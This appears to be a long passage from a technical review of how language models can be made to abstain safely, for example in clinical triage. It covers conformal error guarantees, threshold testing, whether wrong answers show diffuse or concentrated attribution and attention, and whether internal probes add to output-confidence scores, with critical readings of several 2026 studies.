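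Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration answers and 6 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.0%, and the upper bound on the true error rate is about 3.9%. The threshold meets a 5% target, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would make six or fewer errors in only 0.7% of such samples. It doesn't meet a 2% target, even though the observed rate is 2%, because the bound is above 2%.

Small samples limit how low an error rate anyone can certify. At 95% confidence, certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. A 2% limit requires 149, and a 1% limit requires 299.

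This calculation is for one threshold chosen in advance. A user who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to get a false pass, because each threshold could pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each one has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound for 6 errors in 300 from 3.9% to about 5.5%, above the 5% target. The same answers would meet the target if the user tried at most seven thresholds.

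Geifman and El-Yaniv kept the correction small by using binary search, which tests only about 13 thresholds for 5,000 calibration images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The system answered 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration results, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The user can't approve any bad threshold without approving the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ.

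This procedure can stop before it reaches a threshold that could pass. The strictest threshold may accept only 20 calibration answers, too few to meet a 5% target even with no errors. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, starts the sequence at a looser threshold that accepts enough answers to make passing possible. In tests with seven open models solving school maths problems, average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% under a Bonferroni correction, when the target was three quarters of each model's ordinary error rate. Each model had only 67 to 158 calibration problems, about as many as a clinic could have experts label by hand.

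### The July 2026 confidence-interval method

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same kind of bound to language models, in a method from July 2026 that they call CIC. They scored answers with semantic entropy from ten samples, and repeated each experiment with 100 random divisions of the questions into calibration and test halves. These are the results for four of their seven models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test:

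| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage at 5% target | Coverage at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 18.2% | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% |

For the first three models, the average test error rate was below both targets, at 4.1% to 4.4% for the 5% target and 9.0% to 9.2% for the 10% target. With semantic entropy, an uncalibrated score, Qwen answered two thirds of the questions at about a quarter of its usual error rate.

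Dong and Shinnou's proof doesn't quite apply to their experiments. They prove the guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds with the Bonferroni correction, but in the experiments they treat every calibration score as a possible threshold and drop the correction, citing fixed-sequence testing. That method requires stopping at the first failure. Their algorithm continues to the end and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, so neither their proof nor the one for fixed-sequence testing covers it. The test results suggest that this did little harm for the better models. A clinic that wanted the guarantee would have to restore the correction or the stopping rule.

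For Vicuna 13B, the method found no acceptable threshold at the 5% target in 86 of the 100 divisions. In the other 14, the test error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target.

Balaji explains how this can happen even when the guarantee holds. The guarantee limits the chance of issuing a bad threshold across all possible calibration samples, and a sample that yields no threshold counts as a success. If a method issues a threshold in a share P of samples, the chance that an issued threshold is bad can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 0.10 and P = 0.05, every issued threshold could be bad without violating the guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method issued a threshold in 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. They typically missed by a small margin, with error rates 4% to 12% above the target (10.4% to 11.2% for a 10% target). Still, an overseer should check how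 often a procedure finds any threshold before trusting the one it found.

### What a poor score costs

These calculations do not depend on what the score measures. A clinic could compute the attribution entropy of each calibration case, count the errors below each cut-off and obtain a threshold with the same guarantee as one based on semantic entropy. Even if the clinic got the direction wrong and had the system answer when it should defer, the guarantee would still hold, but no threshold would meet a demanding target and the system would pass every case to a person.

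The cost of a poor score is therefore lost coverage. The table below gives the highest coverage possible for a model that gets 10% of cases wrong when the target is 5%. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that calibration data are unlimited:

| AUROC of the score | Share of cases the system can answer |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6% |
| 0.70 | 50% |
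| 0.80 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 90% |

All four systems have the same error rate among their answers, but the first leaves nearly all the work to clinicians. Snyder and colleagues' attribution classifier reached an AUROC of 0.60 in only three of 24 tests. On these assumptions, the classifier would rarely be worth running.

Weak scores perform even worse in practice because calibration sets are finite. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate and a target error rate of 12%. A score with an AUROC of 0.76 could cover half of the answers with about 500 calibration problems. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough to cover half.

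*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) compares a weak and a strong score on real models that describe images. It splits each description into claims, scores them, and removes those below a threshold. If no claims are left, the system has abstained. The weak score is an internal signal, the similarity between a claim's hidden states in the middle and late layers. The strong score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The threshold guarantees that the average share of false claims is at most 17%, counting an empty description as 0%.

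| Model and score | AUROC | Average share of false claims | Abstention | Share of false claims when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, hidden states | 0.556 | 3.0% | 64% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, asking the model | 0.819 | 5.4% | 25% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, hidden states | 0.488 | 6.7% | 73% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, asking the model | 0.716 | 3.7% | 13% | 4% |

All four meet the guarantee, and the stronger score abstains far less often. The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the average share of false claims by the share of descriptions that still had any claims. For Llama, the hidden-state score was no better than guessing, and it met the guarantee mainly by leaving 73 of 100 descriptions empty. About a quarter of the claims in the other 27 were false, though this estimate is rough because there are so few descriptions. Because the guarantee bounds errors as a share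 of all cases, a useless score can meet it by abstaining often enough.

The internal signal did worse in that comparison, but other internal signals do better. Balaji applied the same procedure to five signals, including token probabilities, a probe on hidden states, and a set of 51 measurements of how the model's internal states changed from step to step. For Qwen3.5-4B and a 12% target, coverage was 39% with the probe, 11% with token probabilities, and 2% with the 51 measurements. The guarantee was the same each time, so the differences in coverage came from the signals.

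Conformal methods therefore compete with other ways of setting a threshold, not with internal signals. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which decides when a group of models should act or defer, describes two alternatives. The first is a fixed rule to act when the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. The second chooses the loosest threshold at which accuracy on calibration cases was at least 95%. This is similar to the confidence-bound method, but without the bound. With a 98% accuracy requirement, it would accept the threshold with 6 errors in 300, although the true error rate could easily be 3%.

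*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) found the same split between ranking and calibration in predicting the properties of molecules. The conformal step gave a guarantee about the batch of molecules it selected, but that batch was no better than one of the same size chosen by ranking the model's predictions. The paper recommends reporting the ranking and the calibration step separately. This would also be useful for language models, because a low error rate with a guarantee can come from a good score, a cautious threshold or an easy set of questions.

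### Internal signals as conformal scores

Some conformal procedures already use internal signals. An early example, *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction* (2022), computes its scores from a network's internal features instead of its final output.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to using attribution in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They reason that a model is more likely to be right when its stored knowledge has shaped the answer, and that most of this knowledge is in the feed-forward blocks. For each layer, they measure the share that the feed-forward block contributed to the model's running representation of the text, which is an attribution to an internal component. They also measure how far the representation turned and how close it was to the typical directions for right and wrong answers. A classifier trained on labelled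 examples combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

With Gemma 3 4B, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86 on six sets of questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for average token probability and 0.47 to 0.69 for two attention-based scores. The classifier was trained and the methods in the main comparison were not, so some of its lead may come from the training. It also receives the contributions layer by layer, so the result doesn't show whether their spread alone would help.

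The guarantee works differently from the ones above. The user chooses the share of questions to answer, 1 − α, and the calibration data give a lower bound on accuracy:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Here c/n is the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of its right answers that the system keeps. Suppose n is large, the model is right on 60% of all questions, and the system answers half of them. If the system keeps 75% of the right answers, the lower bound on accuracy among answered questions is 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 90%. With a random score, the system would keep only half of the right answers, and the bound would be 60%, the same as the model's accuracy when it answers every question.

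The derivation treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the two could easily differ by five percentage points, and the binomial bound is meant to allow for such differences. The formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate, but not a strict guarantee. Accuracy among answered questions averaged only 75%.

Wang and colleagues built prediction sets from a different internal signal. At each layer, they measured how much more probable an answer becomes when the model is given the question, then added up the results. Their score gives equal weight to this sum and to how often the answer appeared among the samples. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each, the average set for Qwen2.5 7B had 1.63 options, down from 1.70 with an earlier conformal method. The gain was larger when the calibration and test questions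 came from different subjects. At that average of 1.63, at least a fifth of the questions would still have more than one option in their set and go to a person, even though the target allowed sets to miss the right answer 30% of the time.

The kind of mistake a guarantee limits also matters. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a probe on a robot model's internal states to raise an alarm when a task is going wrong. It sets one threshold using the highest probe score from each successful calibration run. This limits false alarms during successful runs but not missed failures. The paper also describes a version that uses the approach of Angelopoulos and colleagues to limit both false alarms and failures that the probe doesn't catch early. In triage, a guarantee about false alarms alone would save the clinic time but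 would not limit the missed errors that could harm patients.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses a conformal procedure to decide how many high-attribution features an explanation must include to preserve the network's classification. The explanation comes with a guarantee, but the network never abstains. Nobody seems to have tested a conformal threshold on attribution spread, although the procedure would be the same as for any other score.

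### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee for a prediction set is an average over possible calibration samples, but a clinic has only one. With 50 calibration cases and a promised inclusion rate of 90%, the actual rate falls below 85% about 11% of the time, according to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026). More calibration cases reduce this risk, but they don't ensure that future patients resemble past ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) draws the same distinction for probes that monitor AI agents.

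The guarantee also depends on the calibration labels. Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of theirs at random, and LLaVA's abstention rate rose from 25% to 53.5%, because correct answers mislabelled as errors made every threshold look riskier. Random mistakes therefore reduce coverage needlessly without raising the error rate, but systematic ones can be dangerous. If labellers wrongly accept "see a doctor within 48 hours" for patients like the man with asthma, the procedure will certify a threshold that lets such advice through. This could plausibly happen, since the physicians who reviewed his case disagreed about the label.

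Most importantly, the guarantee is an average over inputs. If a system answers 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have asthma, a 5% error target allows 50 errors. The system could give wrong advice to all 40 asthma patients and still meet its target. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee the inclusion rate for every individual input without further assumptions. A clinic can calibrate separately for a group it is worried about, but it then needs enough labelled cases from that group. For asthma and a 5% target, that means at least 59 accepted asthma cases with no errors.

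## Whether errors come with diffuse or concentrated attribution

A clinic that set a threshold on attribution entropy would have to decide whether to defer the cases above it or below it. Snyder and colleagues expected errors to come with diffuse attribution, and Jha and colleagues expected concentrated attribution, but neither had strong evidence about a language model's ordinary mistakes. Two studies from 2026 that compare right and wrong answers directly also disagree.

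### Concentrated flow in answers from documents

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, from May 2026, examines why models answer wrongly even when the retrieved documents contain the answer. LLaMA-3 8B answered questions that require facts from several passages, writing out its reasoning. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers kept 500 right and 500 wrong ones from each of three question sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

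They then built an attribution graph for each answer with transcoders, as Zhao and colleagues did, but added up the contributions token by token. A connection in the graph therefore shows how much one token of the question, documents or answer contributed to another. Six measurements describe each graph:

- the length of the longest path
- the average number of connections per node
- the density, or share of possible connections that exist
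- the share of three-node groups with no connections among them
- the share of three-node groups in which two nodes both feed the third
- the highest PageRank of any node

A node's PageRank is the share of time a random walker following the connections would spend there. The shares sum to one, so the highest PageRank is a kind of top-1 share, like the 0.80 and 0.25 in the earlier four-feature example.

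In all three sets, wrong answers had shorter paths, fewer connections, more isolated groups and a higher maximum PageRank. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen-3 8B, and they describe the flow of evidence in wrong answers as "overly concentrated". They show the averages on radar charts without an AUROC for any single measurement, so it is unclear how well a threshold on maximum PageRank would detect wrong answers.

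Graph size may explain part of the pattern. In a graph with n nodes, the highest PageRank can't be below 1/n, so it tends to be higher in small graphs, which also have less room for long paths. If the model wrote less reasoning before its wrong answers, those graphs would look shallow and concentrated even if it used the documents the same way. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because small graphs are usually denser and the graphs for wrong answers were less dense. But the paper doesn't compare graphs of equal size. Its six measurements also provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because the average number of connections per node is exactly 2(n − 1) times the density.

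The researchers also trained a small neural network to classify the graphs, using 500 from each set and testing on the other 500. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer. This is probably a relative gain, because the paper elsewhere calls a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% a 9% improvement. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labelled answers, while the self-judgement used a fixed, untuned cut-off. The classifier also received the whole graph, so its accuracy doesn't show that concentration was the useful part.

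A further experiment suggests that where attribution goes matters. The researchers gave the model 667 MuSiQue questions with both supporting and distracting passages. In right answers, more attribution flowed among the words of the question, especially in the early layers. In wrong answers, more flowed from the question to answer words that matched the documents. The researchers then adjusted the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among question words by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5, and in later layers they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or 34 more right answers. This supports their account of the errors, but they redirected attention and did not test the effect of making it less concentrated.

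### Diffuse attention in some models but not others

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, September 2026) compared right and wrong answers from four models to short factual questions asked without documents. The study measured attention weights, which are not the same as attributions. For each attention head, it calculated the entropy of the weights and each token's attention weight on itself.

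In LLaMA 3.1 8B, and less strongly in Mistral 7B, attention was more diffuse (higher entropy) in wrong answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy hardly differed between right and wrong answers, but wrong answers had more self-attention in most heads. In LLaMA and Mistral, wrong answers had less self-attention. An entropy threshold that worked on LLaMA might therefore fail to separate right from wrong answers on Phi-4, and a self-attention threshold would need its direction reversed. The reason for these differences is unclear from this study because the models differ in size and design, and Qwen3-32B also reasons at length before answering.

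Two of the paper's measures, entropy and Forman–Ricci curvature, conflict even within LLaMA. Curvature is low when information has to pass through a bottleneck. Jalilifard and colleagues use entropy as a substitute for part of the curvature measure that takes less compute, because evenly spread attention should mean fewer bottlenecks. Higher entropy should therefore come with higher curvature, but LLaMA's wrong answers had higher entropy and lower curvature.

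Length could produce both results. The entropy in the paper covers pairs of tokens, where U is the token that attends and V is the token it attends to:

$$H(U,V) = H(U) + H(V \mid U)$$

Each token's attention weights sum to one, so all tokens count about equally and H(U) is about ln n for a text of n tokens. Doubling the length adds 0.69 to the entropy even if every token attends as narrowly as before. Curvature subtracts a penalty summed over neighbouring tokens, so it tends to fall as the text gets longer. The paper calls its features independent of response length, but only the number of features is fixed, not their values. It doesn't report whether wrong answers were longer.

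Jalilifard and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the measurements from all the heads. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.85 across the four models, two question sets and two sampling temperatures. Adding entropy to the other measurements raised the AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.017. The average gain was 0.015 for Phi-4, whose entropy hardly changed on average, and 0.008 for LLaMA, whose entropy changed most. Entropy can help even when its average hardly changes, because a classifier can use one head that becomes more diffuse and another that becomes more concentrated, even if the two changes cancel out in the average.

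### The same disagreement in other studies

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, tested three models, one of which was an earlier version of the same Mistral model. Van Dijk measured how far attention was from an even distribution over the T tokens a head could read:

$$D = \ln T - H$$

H is the entropy of the attention weights, so a higher D means more concentrated attention. Wrong answers tended to have a higher D than correct ones, with the difference mainly among the most extreme values of D.

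Entropy and D can give opposite results when comparing how diffuse attention is in two texts. Suppose a head attends equally to 10 tokens in a 50-token text, and equally to 20 tokens in a 200-token text. Attention in the longer text is more diffuse by entropy, which rises from 2.30 to 3.00, but more concentrated by D, which rises from 1.61 to 2.30. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the head attends to more tokens in the longer text but to a smaller share of it.

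Longer wrong answers could therefore reconcile van Dijk's result with that of Jalilifard and colleagues. However, van Dijk found that neither prompt length nor answer length predicted errors much better than chance, at least for one model on one set of trivia questions. This makes length a weak explanation for van Dijk's result, and it remains untested as an explanation for what Jalilifard and colleagues found.

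Diffuse attention seems to be a much better warning of error when the prompt includes a supporting passage. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models on questions with true or false answers already attached. When the prompt included a passage with the evidence, attention entropy in the first layer was higher for false answers, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. On three datasets without a passage, the best of the three layers tested gave only 0.489 to 0.774. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done little processing, so the signal may partly reflect the length or wording of the supplied answers. The models also didn't write these answers, so the result may not apply to their own mistakes.

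*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) links errors to concentrated attention. An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention despite having little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. A classifier trained on the amount of attention the strongest sinks received beat the other attention-based detectors on 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Here too, the classifier learned separate weights for many heads, so the result doesn't show that sink attention and errors are related in the same direction in every head.

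| Study | What it measured | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* | highest PageRank in an attribution graph | more concentrated |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | attention entropy | more diffuse in two models, little change in two |
| van Dijk | distance from even attention | more concentrated, mainly at the extremes |
| Aiersilan | first-layer attention entropy, with a passage | more diffuse |
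| Binkowski and colleagues | attention received by the strongest sinks | associated with concentration on sinks |

Results are similarly split for models that describe images. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports more diffuse attention over the image when a model names something that isn't there. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) also reports more diffuse attention overall, but more concentrated attention in certain layers.

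### What else could change the spread

Whether errors come with more diffuse or more concentrated attribution may depend on how many pieces of evidence a question needs. Suppose a prompt has four passages. If the answer depends on only one, the ideal normalised entropy is 0, and a mistake can only make attribution more diffuse. If it depends equally on all four, the ideal is 1, and a mistake can only make attribution more concentrated. If it depends equally on two, the ideal is 0.5, and errors can fall on either side. If half the errors had higher entropy than every right answer and the other half had lower, the AUROC would be 0.5, even though every error had unusual entropy.

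This would explain why attribution looked concentrated in wrong answers to questions that combine several passages, but not why Phi-4 and LLaMA behaved differently on the same questions, or why van Dijk found concentrated attention in wrong answers to trivia questions. It would also make a threshold hard to set in triage, because a right answer for the man with asthma might rest mainly on his carbon dioxide level, or on that together with his oxygen level and the failure of his inhaler.

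Attribution spread also varies with question difficulty. Across six models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found more diffuse attention on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. Diffuse attention could therefore predict errors by marking hard questions, without showing whether the model handled a particular question badly.

Van Dijk found more concentrated attention at names than at most other words, so an answer full of names may look concentrated whether or not it is right. Van Dijk also reports that names made up 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme values, but they made up 67% of all 1,445 words. The top 1% is only about 15 words, so this is weak evidence that the signal itself is concentrated on facts.

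Controlling for such properties can remove a pattern that seemed to hold across models. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored each token in a training set of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. Words of assurance, such as "completely" and "safe", made up 2.4 times their expected share of the highest scores in Llama and 2.6 times in Qwen. But scores also tended to be higher for tokens to which the original model had assigned low probability. When words of assurance were compared only with tokens of similar original probability, the typical ratio was 1.86 in Llama but only 1.10 in Qwen. These are attributions to training data rather than to a prompt, but the studies of right and wrong answers need the same kind of control.

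### Low confidence measured another way

The leave-one-out scores that Yang and colleagues used depend on how confident the network is, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Suppose the network chooses between two classes and gives its choice a probability p. If removing pixel i lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount δᵢ, the drop in probability is approximately

$$A_i \approx p(1-p)\,\delta_i$$

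The interquartile range of the scores is therefore about p(1 − p) times the interquartile range of the δᵢ. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.0099 when p is 0.99, and 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. Two images with identical effects on the log-odds can differ 25-fold in interquartile range because the network is 50% confident about one and 99% confident about the other.

This fits the single-layer detector's failure on high-confidence attacks. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) similarly argues that gradient and leave-one-out attributions both rely on the model's confidence. The single-layer score probably mostly re-measures low output confidence, but settling this would require comparing altered and natural images with the same output probability.

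That explanation doesn't account for the middle-layer version, which also detected high-confidence attacks. But the single-layer result doesn't show whether errors come with diffuse or concentrated attribution, because the factor p(1 − p) cancels when the scores become shares.

Attention may have a related problem, because a detector that used diffuse attention might partly repeat information already available from the output. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) gives examples from models that reason about images, in which diffuse visual attention coincides with sudden rises in next-token entropy.

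### Whether attributions describe the computation

The direction matters only if the scores reflect what the model used. Attention weights often don't, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which holds the information it takes from that token. Binkowski and colleagues point out that many sinks, the tokens that receive a lot of attention, have small value vectors and so contribute little. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to a start marker and 0.05 to each of two words. The normalised entropy of these weights is 0.36, so attribution looks concentrated. If the marker's value vector is a hundredth the size of the other two, the contributions are 0.009, 0.05 and 0.05, and their normalised entropy is 0.84, so attribution looks diffuse.

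Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests of whether attributions are faithful. One removes the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The other removes many random sets of parts and checks whether the attribution scores rank the effects correctly. Attention averaged over heads did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, an earlier and smaller relative of Phi-4. The flat entropy in Phi-4 could therefore mean that the model uses the text in the usual way when it answers wrongly, or that averaged attention is a poor guide to how this family of models uses text.

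Faithfulness can also vary between tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests how well the highest-scoring attention heads and feed-forward layers reproduce a model's behaviour.

On four grammar tasks, integrated gradients and a cheaper method that uses a single gradient scored almost the same, between 1.10 and 1.27.

Integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20 on four arithmetic tasks, while *Matryoshka attribution* reports only 0.14 for the method that needs less compute. Comparing the spread of that method's attributions across these tasks would mean comparing a reasonable measurement with a nearly worthless one.

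Attribution entropy computed from integrated gradients, as in *TriGuard* (2025), depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse which of two inputs looks more diffuse. In the earlier example of f(x) = x₁ + x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changed the attributions for the input (3, 1) from (3, 1) to (1, 1). For the input (2, 2), the same move changes them from (2, 2) to (0, 2). A rule that defers the more diffuse input would therefore defer (2, 2) with the first baseline and (3, 1) with the second.

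Scores can also be unstable. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) notes that gradient-based methods can give drastically different maps for similar inputs, and that averaging over nearby inputs helps but takes much more computation. Even a stable score wouldn't show where the attribution falls. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), a map concentrated on an object and one concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar concentration statistics.

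Attribution graphs follow the computation more closely, but the retrieval study held the attention patterns fixed when it calculated contributions. Its graphs therefore show how information moved through those patterns but not what produced them, so they can't explain why a model attended to the wrong passage. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that reading them as causes requires assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts attribution-based confidence only on the assumption that the attributions are accurate, and a developer would have to justify that assumption.

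Researchers could easily check the attention studies by running the same answers through a copy of the model with random weights. If attention spread still differed between right and wrong answers, the difference would come from the texts, for example from their length, rather than from anything the model had learned. Neither Jalilifard and colleagues nor van Dijk reports this check.

### An experiment that would settle the direction

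The right and wrong answers in these studies differ in too many ways at once. A better experiment would vary the number of facts a question needs and hold the rest constant:

1. Write questions that need one, two or four facts, with each fact in its own passage. Give every question the same number of passages and the same total length.
2. Sample many answers to each question from LLaMA, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, and keep the questions that receive both right and wrong answers.
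3. Match right and wrong answers to the same question on their length and on the probability the model gave them.
4. Attribute the words that state the answer to the passages, both by removing passages and by integrated gradients with two baselines. Drop any method that fails the tests of faithfulness.
5. Compare normalised entropy and the top-1 share separately for each model and number of facts.

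*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical method for the removals. It removes one sentence or reasoning step at a time and records how the log-probability of each later step changes, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of parts. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues also found that how reasoning steps depend on one another differs notably between models and subjects, which is a good reason not to pool the models.

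If a group has 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, all independent, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018, so a value of 0.56 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Deferral means choosing between different patients, so the experiment should also compare different questions that the model gets right equally often.

If wrong answers had more diffuse attributions on one-fact questions and more concentrated ones on four-fact questions, no single threshold could work without an estimate of how many facts each question needs. If the difference went in the same direction in every group and model, a fixed rule would be defensible. If the difference disappeared after matching right and wrong answers on probability, attribution spread would be a compute-intensive way to measure the model's output confidence.

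## Whether internal signals improve on output confidence

An internal signal can detect errors well and still add little for a clinic that already checks the model's output, because both may flag the same cases. Suppose token entropy catches 70 of a system's 100 errors and a probe catches 75. Together they catch 77 if 68 of those errors are the same, but all 100 if only 45 are. The probe's AUROC could be identical either way.

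### Measuring the added value

A fair test has four steps:

1. Collect one model's answers to a set of questions and label them right or wrong.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict errors from several output scores together.
3. Train the same kind of classifier with the internal signal as an extra input.
4. Draw both risk-coverage curves on new questions, and compare the error rates at the coverage the user wants.

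A fair comparison trains both the classifier that uses internal signals and the one that uses output confidence. Otherwise the internal signal may do better only because its classifier learned from labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues' comparison had this weakness, because it tested their trained graph classifier against untrained scores. The two methods should also use similar amounts of computation. Integrated gradients takes 50 to 300 passes through the model, so it should be compared with a score based on several sampled answers rather than a token probability, which the model produces anyway.

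Showing that an internal signal beats one output score proves little, because output scores vary widely in quality. For example, in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned five adapters, small sets of added weights that each produce their own probability for every answer. Their system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is above the highest probability any adapter gives another answer. Suppose the adapters give "emergency department" probabilities between 0.55 and 0.80, and the highest probability for any other option is 0.35. The system then answers "emergency department". If one adapter gave it only 0.30, the system would return more than one option.

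These are the AUROCs for detecting errors with Gemma-2-9B:

| Score | OpenBookQA (four options) | ARC-Challenge (four options) | CoQA (free text) | TriviaQA (free text, no passage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.709 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.866 | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| Entropy of the five adapters' average | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.806 | 0.777 |
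| Lowest probability from any adapter | 0.942 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.833 |

On the four-option questions, semantic entropy performed close to chance, probably because each sampled answer is a single letter, which gives an entailment model almost nothing to compare. An internal signal with an AUROC of 0.70 on ARC-Challenge would easily beat semantic entropy but do worse than the entropy of one token. The ChatGPT Health test also required one of four letters, so semantic entropy might have been just as poor a baseline there.

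The adapters' scores come from output probabilities, so this study doesn't test any internal signal. It also doesn't show much benefit from the credal rule on four-option questions, where averaging the same five adapters did equally well.

### Adding a probe to semantic entropy

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a probe adds to output scores. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions each: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the options removed). Another model judged the answers. They used 700 questions from each set for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing.

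Phillips and colleagues used three entropy-based scores. These were the answer's average log-probability, the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers, and the output of a probe trained to predict semantic entropy without sampling. They then trained another probe to predict whether the answer would be correct, using hidden states from just before the model began to write. They used logistic regression to combine this correctness probe with each of the three scores.

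The argument for combining a probe with semantic entropy is that semantic entropy can't separate answers that all score zero. Qwen gave many such answers on TriviaQA, some of them wrong. Suppose 400 answers have a semantic entropy of 0, and 60 of them are wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy has to accept all 400 or none, so it can't bring their error rate below 15%. If a probe picks out 100 of them that include 45 of the errors, and the system abstains on those 100, the other 300 have an error rate of 5%. Among Qwen's zero-entropy answers, the probe generally gave the wrong ones higher risk scores than the correct ones.

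The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. These are the AUROCs averaged over the three sets of questions:

| Model | Log-probability | Log-probability and probe | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy and probe | Probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.670 | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.744 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.636 | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.771 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.595 | 0.759 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.751 |
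| Ministral 8B | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.802 | 0.738 | 0.693 |

The probe improved on log-probability in all four models. Neither score requires generating extra answers, so the probe is clearly worth using when compute is limited. Adding the probe to semantic entropy helped Qwen and Gemma but hurt Llama and Ministral. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, this addition lowered AUROC in seven and improved the area under the risk-coverage curve in seven. With only 150 test questions, many of these differences could be due to chance.

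An extra input shouldn't make a good classifier worse, so the fault is probably in how the signals were combined. Phillips and colleagues trained the logistic regression that combines the probe with semantic entropy on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit 700 questions almost perfectly, so it looks far more reliable on them than it would on new ones. They call the resulting bias mild, but for Ministral on MedicalQA, the combination had an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.772 for semantic entropy alone and 0.569 for the probe alone. A sensible combination would have given the probe almost no weight, so the experiment may understate what the probe can add.

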